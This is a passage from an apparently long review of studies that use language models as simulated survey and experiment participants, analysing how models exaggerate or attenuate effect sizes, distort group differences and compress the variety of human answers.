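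It is also unclear whether the models followed the steps, because they had to list reasons but could output only a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro does hidden reasoning before it answers, so it could have made the list there. GPT-4o mini has no such stage, so it had to give its rating immediately. Claude Sonnet 4 does extended reasoning first only if the user turns that feature on. If Claude ran in its standard mode, it improved proportionally as much as Gemini without writing down any reasons, which would mean that the wording of the prompt was enough to produce the improvement.

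If the models were allowed to write out their reasons, researchers could check that they had completed Step 1, but not that the reasons determined the rating. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' explanations omitted parts of the prompt that had systematically affected their answers.

Another problem is that the worked example ends with a rating of 6. A model may treat that number as an anchor and give ratings closer to it, regardless of the reasoning. This could explain why the example reduced GPT's RMSE from 0.811 to 0.565 but improved its effect sizes only modestly. If GPT's ratings had been too low, moving them towards 6 would have corrected their overall level without changing the differences between them much. But anchoring is a poor explanation for the larger effects in Claude and Gemini. Sam gives an approximate answer and gets a high rating, so copying the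 example should raise Jamie's ratings when Jamie is vague and, for a trait like competence, narrow the gap between vague and precise answers.

For Claude and Gemini, it seems more likely that the example revealed what the experiment was about. Under the plain prompt, a model reads one reply, and nothing in the text draws attention to its precision. The example reasoning contrasts an approximate answer with an exact one, which makes precision stand out as the feature to consider. Human participants who guess a study's purpose can react similarly. Mühlenbernd proposes testing people directly by varying whether they have access to the alternative wording. If seeing both replies also enlarged the effects in people, the models' reaction to the example would look less like a fault. Repeating the models' test with an example answer of 3, or with an example unrelated to numbers, would show how much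 of their reaction is due to the example's answer of 6 and how much to its topic.

If the anchor corrects the level of the ratings and the word "balanced" shrinks the effects, the combined prompt could improve both RMSE and CDS without any pragmatic reasoning. This explanation would fit the results for GPT and Claude, whose RMSE was lowest with the combined prompt. It fits Gemini's results less well, because the worked example increased Gemini's RMSE.

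The paper's appendix presents a sample of the plain prompt as the one for "competent", but the printed text asks how confident Jamie sounds, on a scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident". If the actual queries contained the same mix-up, the study would be comparing models' ratings of confidence with people's ratings of competence, and the ratio for that trait would be meaningless. The error is more likely confined to the appendix, since the printed motives prompt asks about competence throughout. Mühlenbernd has published the ratings on GitHub, and anyone who relies on the results for a single trait should compare the materials there with the printed prompts.

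### How far the results extend

Mühlenbernd describes the differences between the models as "architecture-dependent", but the study cannot separate architecture from other factors. It tests only one model from each company, and the three differ in size, age, training and whether they reason before answering. The paper calls them all "frontier models", although GPT-4o mini was OpenAI's small, cheap model of 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model when it came out in 2025. Perhaps Gemini exaggerated because it reasoned its way to a firm conclusion about Jamie, and GPT did not because it answered at once. Training is an equally possible explanation. Running one model with its reasoning turned on and off would test the first idea. Mühlenbernd leaves the cause open because the companies do not publish enough about how they trained the models.

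Memory of the human results is unlikely to explain GPT's better effect sizes. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini about six months before the volume containing the human study came out on 24 January 2025 (Schwarz, 2025, *Proceedings of ELM 3 published*). Related experiments on precise and approximate numbers had appeared by 2023, so the model's training data may have included the general finding that precise speakers sound more competent. That finding would help the model predict the direction of the effects more than their sizes.

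All ten effects come from one kind of wording in six scenarios, and Mühlenbernd warns against assuming that the results apply to politeness, formality or other ways in which language affects a speaker's image. The results for Claude and Gemini cannot show that models exaggerate social judgements in general, because the scale would leave less room for exaggeration if people felt more strongly about the trait or scenario. All three models are also now old. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, likewise got the direction of effects mostly right but inflated their size, though they tested simulated participants on other tasks.

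Mühlenbernd writes that the results fit a wider pattern, with earlier studies finding that models overestimated human effects by a factor of 2 to 10. That range is best treated as unconfirmed. Hullman and colleagues, summarising two large comparisons covering 156 and 70 experiments, say only that the models' effects were larger than the human ones on average. Park and colleagues' results do include factors as high as 8, but these are for standardised effects and so are not comparable with Mühlenbernd's ratios of raw effects.

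## Inflated effects in simulated experiments

Mühlenbernd tested one kind of wording in six scenarios. Other researchers have rerun large collections of past experiments with simulated participants and compared the results with the originals. In the two largest collections, of 70 and 156 experiments, the models tended to get the direction of the effects right but made them too large.

### Seventy survey experiments

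Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. All were preregistered, meaning that the original researchers recorded their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. The archive contains 469 effects and 119,330 participants (a 2024 preprint gives different counts). The team then used GPT-4 to simulate participants and predict the effects.

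The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but were too large. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, says they were around twice the real size.

The re-analysis by Shao and colleagues makes it possible to work out a more exact figure for the 156 effects that the original researchers hypothesised. Let k be the typical size of GPT-4's effects divided by the typical size of the human effects, where "typical" means the root mean square, and let r be the correlation between the two. GPT-4's mean squared error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero, is then approximately:

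1 + k² − 2 × r × k

GPT-4's error was 10% lower than the error from always predicting zero, so the fraction is 0.90. With r = 0.81, k is 1.56. The slope is r ÷ k, or 0.52, so a predicted effect of 1 point corresponds to an effect of about half a point in people. This agrees with Bickley's figure of "around twice".

Part of this shrinkage corrects for imperfect prediction rather than exaggeration. GPT-4's effects were 1.56 times as large as the measured human effects, whereas shrinkage due to exaggeration alone would imply 1.92 times (1 ÷ 0.52). But sampling error makes measured human effects more extreme on average than the true ones. The true exaggeration would be 1.92 if GPT-4's predictions correlated perfectly with the true effects, so the real figure should lie between about 1.6 and 1.9. A narrow spread of model answers cannot explain the exaggeration, because Shao and colleagues divided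 both sets of effects by the human standard deviation.

The correlations remained high for the many studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 was not simply remembering results. They also remained high for prominent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But correlations don't measure the size of effects, so these two checks can't show whether the exaggeration is the same for new studies or other models.

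Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions in a single large experiment. The correlations across their 606 effects were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. They may have been lower because interventions aimed at the same behaviour often have similar effects. If every message raises vaccination intentions by one to two points, a forecaster must predict very small differences to rank the messages correctly.

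### 156 published experiments

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals. Participants in these experiments read a short scenario and respond to it, as Jamie's listeners did. The 2025 revision covers GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, 73–81% of main effects and 46–63% of interactions replicated.

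Interactions are harder to reproduce partly because they are harder to measure. In a two-by-two experiment like Jamie's, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect, so an interaction of the same size in points is much more likely to fail to reach significance. The original interactions are also more likely to have been flukes, which a model should not reproduce.

The models' effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones, measured by Fisher's z. This is a transformation of r, here the correlation between a participant's condition and their answer:

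z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

A human r of 0.20 gives a Fisher z of 0.20. Doubling or tripling that z gives a model r of 0.38 or 0.54. For two equal groups, these correlations correspond to a Cohen's d of 0.83 or 1.29, compared with 0.41 in people.

Like d, Fisher's z is larger when answers vary less. Cui and colleagues note that the models' confidence intervals were narrower, which suggests less noisy data. The two- to threefold figure therefore reflects both exaggerated differences and less variation, and does not show that GPT-4 exaggerated more here than in the 70 survey experiments.

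The models also produced significant effects in 68–83% of cases where the original study had found none. This could happen without any exaggeration of the effects if the models' answers vary less than people's. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 points, the human standard deviation is 1 point and each condition has 100 people. The human study will find a significant effect only about 11% of the time. If a model shows the same 0.1-point effect with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the same number of answers will give a significant result about 81% of the time.

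If the true effects were exactly zero and the models reproduced those null effects, only about 5% of the results would be significant, however little the answers varied. So either many of the original studies with null results missed small real effects, or the models produced effects that people do not have. Larger human studies could distinguish these explanations. If the models are reproducing real effects, their effects should usually have the same sign as those found with more participants.

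Until someone checks it in people, a significant result from a model is very little evidence that people would show the same effect. If 50 of 100 effects were significant in people, a model at the middle of the reported ranges would find about 38 of those 50, but would also report significant effects for about 38 of the other 50. The direction of an effect is more informative, because models get the sign wrong less often than they would by guessing, which would be wrong about half the time.

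Replication rates were significantly lower for studies of socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics. Developers train models to avoid prejudiced answers, which may suppress some effects that people show. A model that exaggerates the effects of a job applicant's experience might therefore show no effect of the applicant's race.

### Smaller comparisons, with mixed results

The effect of a manipulation varies from study to study, so *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* is useful because it compares several models on the same experiment. In the human experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 278 saw only the headlines, and 244 also saw a label showing an AI system's assessment, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". For each human rating, the researchers gave a model the headline, the label if there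 was one, and the participant's political affiliation and any available demographic details.

The study reports effects as partial η², the share of variance an effect accounts for once the other factors are set aside. For two groups of roughly equal size, d is approximately 2 × √(η² ÷ (1 − η²)). The last column of the table shows how much more accurate people found headlines that favoured their own political side than headlines that favoured the other.

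| | Label effect, partial η² | Label effect, approximate d | Label × affiliation, partial η² | Own-side advantage, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.09 | negligible | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | 0.90 | 0.011 | about 0 |

Llama's label effect is 56 times the human effect in partial η² but only about eight times in d, because η² grows with the square of the effect. Even measured in d, this small model responded far more strongly to the label than people did, though it ignored political sides completely. GPT-5.2's label and political-side effects were both close to human size, and Gemma's were both smaller than the human effects.

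Some labels should raise ratings and others lower them, so a model that overreacted to every label could still get the average label effect right. The researchers therefore also compared the models' rating changes with people's for 63 combinations of headline, affiliation and label. GPT-5.2's changes correlated with people's at 0.86 and were close to them in size. Gemma's correlated at 0.85 but were smaller than people's. GPT-5.2's close match is encouraging, but it comes from a single experiment in which the human label effect was tiny.

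Models also exaggerate effects when there is no experimental message or label. People tend to describe their own personality more favourably than other people's, a pattern known as self-enhancement. *The Structure, Inflation, and Malleability In Large Language Models’ Representations* (Hu, Garcia-Arch and Korn, 2026) reports five studies in which models reproduced this pattern but overestimated its size. Changing the prompt and anchoring the models to human data reduced the error. The conference abstract does not name the models or give the size of the overestimate, so it is mainly evidence for the direction of the error.

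A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to random groups of users, provide a counterexample. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used an archive of thousands of headline tests from the website Upworthy. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to predict how often a typical user would click on each headline. The predictions recovered only 39% of the human effect.

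That figure may combine errors of size and direction. Suppose a model always got the size of the difference right but picked the wrong headline as the winner in 30% of tests. If the human winner always counts as the treatment, the model's average effect would be 40% of the human one (70% minus 30%). Either way, halving GPT-4o mini's predictions to correct for the usual exaggeration would have made them worse.

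### Four explanations and their predictions

A model that correctly predicts the direction of an effect may overestimate its size because it guesses what the researcher hopes to find, but there are at least four other possible reasons. Real participants may skim, which would make the human effects unusually small. Models may have learned from a scientific literature in which effects are inflated. A change in the prompt may lead a model to imagine other differences that the researcher did not intend. A model may also give the typical person's answer in each condition, although real averages come from a mixture of people.

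These explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | When the true human effect is zero | In unpublished studies | In large preregistered studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People skim | No model effect | Same exaggeration | Same exaggeration |
| Models absorb published findings | Effects that the literature leads a model to expect | Less exaggeration if models recall particular results, otherwise the same | More exaggeration, because the human effects are not inflated |
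| Models imagine other differences | Spurious effects in either direction | Same errors | Same errors |
| Models give typical answers | Usually no model effect | Same errors | Same errors |

### Inattentive participants

If some participants miss the manipulation and answer as if it were absent, the measured effect is the full effect multiplied by the share of participants who noticed the manipulation. Suppose "about" lowers an attentive reader's rating of Jamie by one point. If 30% of readers overlook the word, the average falls by only 0.7 points. A model that processes every word would then seem to exaggerate the effect, even though it correctly predicted how an attentive person would respond.

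*Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, a paper on simulating specific individuals, mentions that models appeal to researchers partly because they do not tire. If this explanation is right, the same quality would cause error, because a simulated participant would need to get bored as often as a real one to show effects of the same size.

Inattention could explain all of GPT-4's exaggeration in the 70 survey experiments only if between about 36% and 48% of participants missed the manipulation completely. Some people do rush through online surveys, and others may read a message without thinking much about it, but these percentages seem too high for inattention to be the whole cause.

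Comparisons of several models with the same people are stronger evidence, because the participants' attention cannot explain why the models differ. In Mühlenbernd's study, Gemini's main effects were more than twice as large as the human effects, while GPT-4o mini's were close to human size or smaller. In the headline experiment, Llama exaggerated the label effect and Gemma attenuated it. Inattentive participants could still make all the models look somewhat more prone to exaggeration than they are.

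Claude Sonnet 4's interaction effects are also hard to reconcile with inattention among the human participants. Someone who reads Jamie's reply but skips the description of the insurance agent will still react to "about", but not more strongly because an agent is asking. Skimming should therefore weaken human interaction effects at least as much as main effects, which would make a model's interaction effects look at least as exaggerated as its main effects. But Claude Sonnet 4 exaggerated the main effects much more than the interaction effects.

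Researchers could test this explanation by recalculating the human effects using only participants who passed an attention check. The check should come before the manipulation. Otherwise, the manipulation may influence who passes, and the two groups will no longer be comparable. If the exaggeration mostly disappeared among attentive people, the problem would lie in how models simulate attention, not in how they judge Jamie.

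### Inflated published findings

Published effects are often larger than those found in replications. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large replication project in which success rates were similar across several disciplines. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the project repeated only positive results.

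A model trained on the original papers might therefore learn effects that are about two and a half times too large. It might also learn that manipulations generally work, since journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. That would help explain why models show so many effects where people show none.

The replication rates fit this explanation too. Models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects in Cui and colleagues' collection, while only about half of the findings in the replication project replicated with new participants. The two projects used different studies, and scenario experiments may replicate more easily than others. But if a similar share of the 156 experiments would fail with new participants, the models reproduced many results that people would not.

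However, absorbing inflated findings cannot explain why the models' effects were two to three times as large as the published ones, because a model that had learned the literature's effect sizes would match them. If the published effects were already inflated two and a half times, the models' standardised effects would be five to seven and a half times the true ones. Reduced spread is an obvious candidate for the additional inflation.

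The explanation fits the 70 survey experiments better. Preregistration and large samples make their results less vulnerable to selective reporting, and most of the hypothesised effects were not significant. A model that predicted effects of the size found in journals would exaggerate the human effects in these experiments, as GPT-4 did.

GPT-4's accuracy on unpublished studies rules out the simplest memory explanation, that it remembers the result of each experiment. But it could still have learned from many older studies that a certain kind of message changes people's minds by, say, half a standard deviation, then applied this to a new message. Comparing the slopes for published and unpublished studies would test this. If both were near 0.52, memory of particular papers would explain little of the exaggeration, while a slope near 1 for the unpublished studies would make it the most likely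 cause.

### Unstated differences between conditions

Suppose a researcher asks simulated shoppers whether they would buy a jar of honey at $6 or at $12. The prompt doesn't describe the shop, so a model may answer as if the $6 jar were in an ordinary supermarket and the $12 jar in a delicatessen, or even as if the shopper were richer at the higher price. The researcher wanted to change only the price but has changed other things too. The marketing researchers George Gui and Olivier Toubia have drawn attention to this problem.

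Human participants also infer missing details, and some will assume that a $12 jar contains better honey. But they have their own income, tastes and mood, which random assignment makes similar on average in the two groups. A model has to generate whatever the prompt leaves out, including these traits, so the manipulation can affect the simulated person as well as that person's answer.

This would produce effects where people show none, as in Cui and colleagues' results. Running the model more often would not help, because it would infer the same unstated differences every time. The errors could either attenuate or exaggerate effects. If a model infers from a high price that the shopper is richer, it will underestimate how much the price deters them. If it infers from a doctor's appeal for vaccination that the reader already trusts doctors, it will exaggerate the appeal's effect. The explanation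 therefore accounts well for erratic results, but it accounts for GPT-4's general overestimate only if the inferred differences usually reinforce the intended one.

Describing each participant more fully should reduce the problem, because the model has fewer details to invent. Park and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5.5 are consistent with this, since giving the model people's interview and survey answers reduced the inflation of d. But part of the improvement came from a more realistic spread, and an almost fivefold inflation remained even though the model had a great deal of information about each person. Invented personal traits are therefore unlikely to be the main cause in that study. Invented details of the situation could still matter, because an interview about someone's life doesn't cover what kind of shop sells the honey.

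A researcher could test this more directly by describing the shop in both prompts and checking whether the price effect changes. The researcher could also ask the model afterwards what kind of shop or shopper it had assumed, though it might invent an answer only when asked.

### Typical answers

An average rating combines the ratings of people who react differently. Suppose that 60% of readers take one point off Jamie's competence for saying "about", and the other 40% don't mind. The average falls by 0.6 points. A model that always gives the typical reader's answer would take off the full point, which is 1.67 times the human effect. That ratio happens to be within the range calculated for GPT-4. But if only 40% of readers minded, the typical reader would take off nothing and the model would show no effect.

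So typical answers can both exaggerate and attenuate effects. The same is true if a model only leans towards the typical answer. For a yes-or-no question on which a share p of people say yes, a model might say yes with probability:

p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

Sampling at temperature 0.5 would distort effect sizes even if a model had learned the true share of people who agree. If a message raises human agreement from 50% to 60%, the model's agreement would rise from 50% to 69%, nearly twice the human effect. But if a message raises human agreement from 10% to 20%, the model's would rise from about 1% to 6%, about half the human effect. At this temperature, a small effect is exaggerated when between about 26% and 74% of people agree, and attenuated when opinion is more one-sided.

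This may be relevant to the Upworthy tests, where few readers click on any one headline and GPT-4o mini attenuated the effects. The comparison is imperfect because the model estimated a click rate rather than deciding whether to click. A cleaner test would check whether exaggeration on the yes-or-no questions in an archive of experiments is greatest where human answers are close to evenly split.

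Simulating many different people should help, because only some of them would mind the word "about", but the profiles must include the characteristics that determine who minds it. Age, gender and education may be poor predictors of who minds a vague answer, in which case the model gives the typical answer for nearly every profile.

This explanation has difficulty with cases where models show a significant effect and people show none. If most people don't react to a manipulation, the typical answer shouldn't change either. The explanation could still hold if the models' effects in those cases are tiny in scale points and significant only because the answers hardly vary. If the effects are large, the models must be reacting to something that most people ignore, and imagined differences or an expectation that manipulations work would be a better explanation.

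The idea that models give typical answers has a clear advantage over the other explanations because it accounts for both reduced spread and wrong effect sizes, and predicts which effects a model should exaggerate or attenuate.

### Human forecasters

Human forecasters probably overestimate effect sizes too. A forecaster who reads a message carefully may forget that participants will skim it, and one who relies on published studies will start from inflated figures. In the replication project, someone who took the original results at face value would have expected a median correlation of 0.25, but the replications had a median of 0.10. Experts can therefore overestimate by as much as a model does.

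The usual comparisons between models and forecasters do not settle whether people overestimate effects as much as models do, because they report correlations, which do not measure the size of the predicted effects. In the 70 survey experiments, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts by GPT-4 and 119 experts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's combined forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89 and the experts' at 0.87, while GPT-3.5's correlated at only 0.07.

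Absolute and squared errors depend on size, but they don't show whether a prediction was too high or too low. *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a study of how well people predict the effects of messages about masks, scores its forecasters on both. It also expresses the observed effects as Cohen's d, so the same data could be used to calculate the forecasters' average signed error. The comparison needed here is between that average for people and for a model, calculated on the same effects.

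Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Averaging helps when one forecaster overestimates an effect and the other underestimates it. But if both expect double the real effect, their average will also be double.

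## Attenuation, group differences and missing variety

The models in the two large collections of experiments mostly exaggerated human effects, but models can also fail to react to something that matters a lot to people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words, sometimes only a single letter, in each of 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies. In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him, and the reworded version changes "shame" to "shave".

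Each of 374 Americans was randomly assigned either the original or the reworded scenarios and rated how ethical each action was, from −4 to 4. Four language models rated both versions, ten times each. One was CENTAUR, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human answers from 160 experiments. The table shows how much a scenario's average rating changed between the two versions, regardless of direction.

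| | Average shift, points | Share of the human shift |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 19% |

These shifts have no sign, so they do not establish attenuation on their own. For GPT-4o mini, the paper also gives the average rating of each scenario, so attenuation can be checked for that model. Its ratings moved in the same direction as people's in 24 of the 30 scenarios. It attenuated 22 of those 24 effects, and the median Effect Size Ratio (ESR) across the 24 was about 0.10. For example, changing the elder's humiliation to a shave raised the average human rating by 3.42 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.08.

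GPT-4o mini exaggerated the other two effects. For example, people were 0.97 points more lenient about copying a classmate's notes than about copying exam answers, and the model was 1.43 points more lenient. In six scenarios, the model's ratings changed in the opposite direction from people's. For example, people thought less of someone who stayed to help a colleague start a car if that meant missing the start of their own wedding rather than a concert, but GPT-4o mini rated the wedding version higher.

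For the other three models, the averages alone show attenuation overall. A model's average shift in the human direction cannot exceed its average shift regardless of direction, so even CENTAUR moved at most 57% as far as people. The limits of the scale do not explain this attenuation either. Every rewording moved the human average away from the nearer end of the scale, and GPT-4o mini's original ratings were mostly close to the ends, so it had plenty of room to move.

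Schröder and colleagues argue that models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning, so they give a sentence a similar rating to a familiar one it resembles. A model might also take "shave" for a misprint, even though the instructions said that odd words were not errors. A small change in wording does not always lead to attenuation, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exaggerated the effect of adding "about" to Jamie's reply. But people often put "about" before a price, and hardly anyone has written about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, as one reworded scenario does.

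The researchers designed the rewordings to expose this weakness, so the study shows how badly models can understate an effect but not how often they do. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. The figures are from the August 2025 version of the paper, which the researchers revised in October 2026.

### Groups that look too alike

Pollsters and market researchers often compare groups of people instead of wordings. The effect is then the gap between two groups' answers, such as the difference between the shares of Catholics and atheists who agree with a statement. Nobody assigns people to these groups at random, so the gap doesn't show what being Catholic causes, but a model can still exaggerate or attenuate it.

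Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, used language models to simulate real respondents to two US surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity. For each person, the model received a profile of 15 facts, such as income and religion, and eight of the person's survey answers. The researchers then recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer to another question. They examined about 2,500 differences between groups that were clear in the human data and at least 5 percentage points wide. In the median of eleven open-weight models, the typical difference was about a fifth of its size in the human data.

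The prompts contained enough information to do better. A standard statistical model given the same answers and profiles recovered 74% of the typical difference in the inequality survey and 55% in the identity survey. That model had an advantage, though, because the researchers had fitted it to other people's answers to the same questions, and such answers don't exist for a new question.

The attenuation was uneven. In the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes. Differences between income groups kept 71% of their human size. Differences in circumstances between religious groups kept 63% of theirs, but the typical difference in attitudes between these groups disappeared. Some differences changed sign. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say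 that the federal government is not responsible for adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models atheists were more likely to say so.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the remaining differences came from the individual or from the demographic label, by giving the models one person's earlier answers together with another person's profile. Among real respondents, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to hold investments outside a retirement account than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. When they sorted the simulated answers by the income in the prompt, the gap was 51 points. When they sorted the same answers by the real incomes of the people who had given the earlier answers, it was 2 points. So the models answered mainly as a typical person with the income in the prompt would, and the earlier answers made little difference.

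### Groups that look too different

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found the opposite error. They gave two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two Llama models (3.1 8B and 3.3 70B) a demographic profile and asked how that person would answer. The questions came from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries for the latter. For each question, they calculated the share of each group's answers at the high end of the scale, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest shares.

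For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the human one in the US survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. One question was about how much responsibility the government, rather than individuals, should have for making sure everyone is provided for. Real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while simulated answers differed by 74 points.

Chance probably explains some of the typical inflation. Chen and colleagues took the human gaps from the full surveys but the simulated gaps from about 100 respondents per question, and the highest and lowest of several small groups will differ by chance even if the groups have no real differences. Suppose seven political categories have 14 simulated respondents each, and every respondent has the same 18% chance of expressing great confidence in banks. The gap between the highest and lowest category would still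 average about 27 points, compared with a real gap of 11 points in the survey. Simulated answers tend to vary less than this example assumes, so chance should contribute less than it does here.

Chance cannot explain the most extreme results. The 95% confidence interval for the 74-point gap runs from 60 to 86 points. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks but up to 67% in the models'. With seven categories and 100 answers, chance alone would typically produce only about 6%. The increase from 1.5% to 67% is about 45-fold but, as with Llama's label effect, the exaggeration is much smaller in Cohen's d, at about 11.5-fold. Part of this 11.5-fold exaggeration comes from the models' narrower spread.

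Smith and colleagues reported that the Pew Research Center's simulated respondents also exaggerated group differences and made some answers look nearly universal. According to Wang and colleagues, Pew gave a language model the profile and earlier answers of each member of its survey panel, then had the model complete new questionnaires as that person, with one answer per question. The inequality survey that Wang and colleagues used came from the same panel, so the two teams reached opposite results with much the same kind of respondent. Pew's results also changed with the choice of AI model.

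Smith and colleagues reported especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults, which could widen or narrow the gaps between groups. Suppose 40% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats support a policy. If a model gets Democrats right but puts Republicans at 25%, the gap grows from 30 points to 45. If it puts Republicans at 55%, the gap shrinks to 15.

Simulated respondents also did poorly on politics in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026). They anticipated the direction of group differences on three of the four dimensions tested, but not on ideology. In a pilot with a 2024 survey, the simulated ideological gap had the right direction on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than the 16 expected by chance.

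### Both errors across ten surveys

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys on seven topics, including health, crime and politics. Depending on the topic, the models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups. They rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. The models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no job.

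Overall, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Attenuation alone could not cause this. Suppose that 50% of all respondents and 60% of one group agree with a statement, so the average is 10 points off for that group. A model that halves the group's difference from the average estimates 55% for the group and is 5 points off. To be less accurate than the average, a model has to more than double the difference, give it the wrong sign, or start from the wrong overall level. A model with an overall level of 35% would estimate 45% for the group and be 15 points off, even though its 10-point difference was right. The models must therefore have had some serious fault other than attenuation, but the result does not show that the fault lay in the differences between groups.

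A group difference that appears attenuated can actually be reversed. Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises a comparison by the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group of 604 professionals with 120 simulated ones. When asked about terminology, about 70% of the real professionals used terms from user-experience design (UX), compared with 84% of the simulated ones. Among product managers, the figures were 44% and 93%. The real product managers were therefore 26 points below the overall figure, while the simulated ones were 9 points above it. The article treats this as a shrunken difference between roles, but enlarging the simulated difference to correct it would have increased the error.

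### Missing variety

Compressed spread means that a model's simulated answers vary less than real people's. It was one of the earliest problems found with simulated surveys. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* gave ChatGPT the characteristics of people who had answered the American National Election Study in 2016 or 2020, and asked it to rate how warmly each person felt towards various social and political groups. ChatGPT's ratings varied less than the real respondents' ratings.

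Later studies have found the same pattern. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* used simulated respondents to predict the answers to a survey. They ranked 22 questions by average answer fairly well (rank correlation 0.71), but agreed with one another more than real people did. The re-runs of operations-management experiments described earlier matched many of the original test results but did not reproduce the distribution of human answers. In the Nielsen Norman comparison, the simulated professionals used about a dozen different terms and the real ones more than 50, though there were five times as many real professionals, which would produce more terms anyway.

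Compressed spread is easy to overlook because giving everyone the most common answer is a good way to predict individuals. If 60% of a group agrees with a statement, a model that answers "agree" for every member is right 60% of the time. A model that answers "agree" for a random 60% of them reproduces the group's variety but is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Chen and colleagues built a simple table that gives each person the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The table includes no variation within a group, yet it predicted 59% of the US answers correctly, and none of the four language models did better.

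Attempts to make simulated individuals more accurate can therefore make the simulated public less realistic. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports an example with 340 respondents, two survey questions and three models, in which some prompts improved the match with individual answers but worsened the match with the overall distribution.

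The same problem affects the most detailed simulations. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins of real Americans reproduced individual answers with 75% accuracy across 19 preregistered studies. But if 75% of people agree with a statement, a twin that always agrees is right 75% of the time and never identifies anyone who disagrees. Wang and colleagues, citing the project's later published version, say that twins given hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins given only demographics.

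### How variety can vanish while gaps widen

If a model gives every simulated member of a group the group's typical answer, variety within the group disappears. The gap between groups can then grow or shrink, as treatment effects can. In this invented example, two groups of equal size answer two yes-or-no questions.

| | Group A, yes | Group B, yes | Gap, points | Everyone, yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
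| Question 1, people | 60% | 40% | 20 | 50% |
| Question 1, typical answers | 100% | 0% | 100 | 50% |
| Question 2, people | 80% | 60% | 20 | 70% |
| Question 2, typical answers | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The real gap between the groups is 20 points on both questions. On question 1 the majorities disagree, so the model multiplies the gap by five, to 100 points. The overall share answering yes is still 50%, and answers across the whole sample vary as much as the real ones. A pollster who checked only those two figures would find nothing wrong, although group membership now explains all of the variation instead of 4%. On question 2 both majorities say yes, so the gap disappears and the public looks unanimous.

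A model that only leans towards typical answers would produce milder versions of both errors. This would explain why Pew found both exaggerated group differences and nearly universal answers in the same simulated surveys. But if a model knows each group's real opinions, giving the typical answer may create a tie between two groups but will not reverse their order. A model that puts atheists ahead of Catholics on retirement income, where real Catholics were far ahead, must be wrong about what Catholics or atheists think.

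### What decides which error appears

The findings of flattened and inflated gaps conflict partly because the researchers counted different gaps. Wang and colleagues counted only differences that were clear among people, whereas Chen and colleagues also included questions on which real groups hardly differ. Suppose the real gaps on four questions are 2, 2, 20 and 20 points, and a model shows a gap of 10 points on each. It exaggerates the small gaps fivefold and halves the large ones. The ratio of the model's gap to the real gap is 0.5 if only the large gaps are counted, but the median ratio across all four questions is 2.75. A model would produce this pattern if its answers roughly reflected that groups differ, but barely reflected how much they differ on a given question.

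The teams also treated the direction of a gap differently. In Wang and colleagues' ratio, a reversed gap counts as negative and lowers the median. Chen and colleagues compared the highest group with the lowest, whichever groups those were, so a reversed gap could still count as exaggeration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the wrong group highest in half of the US comparisons and 72% of those from the World Values Survey.

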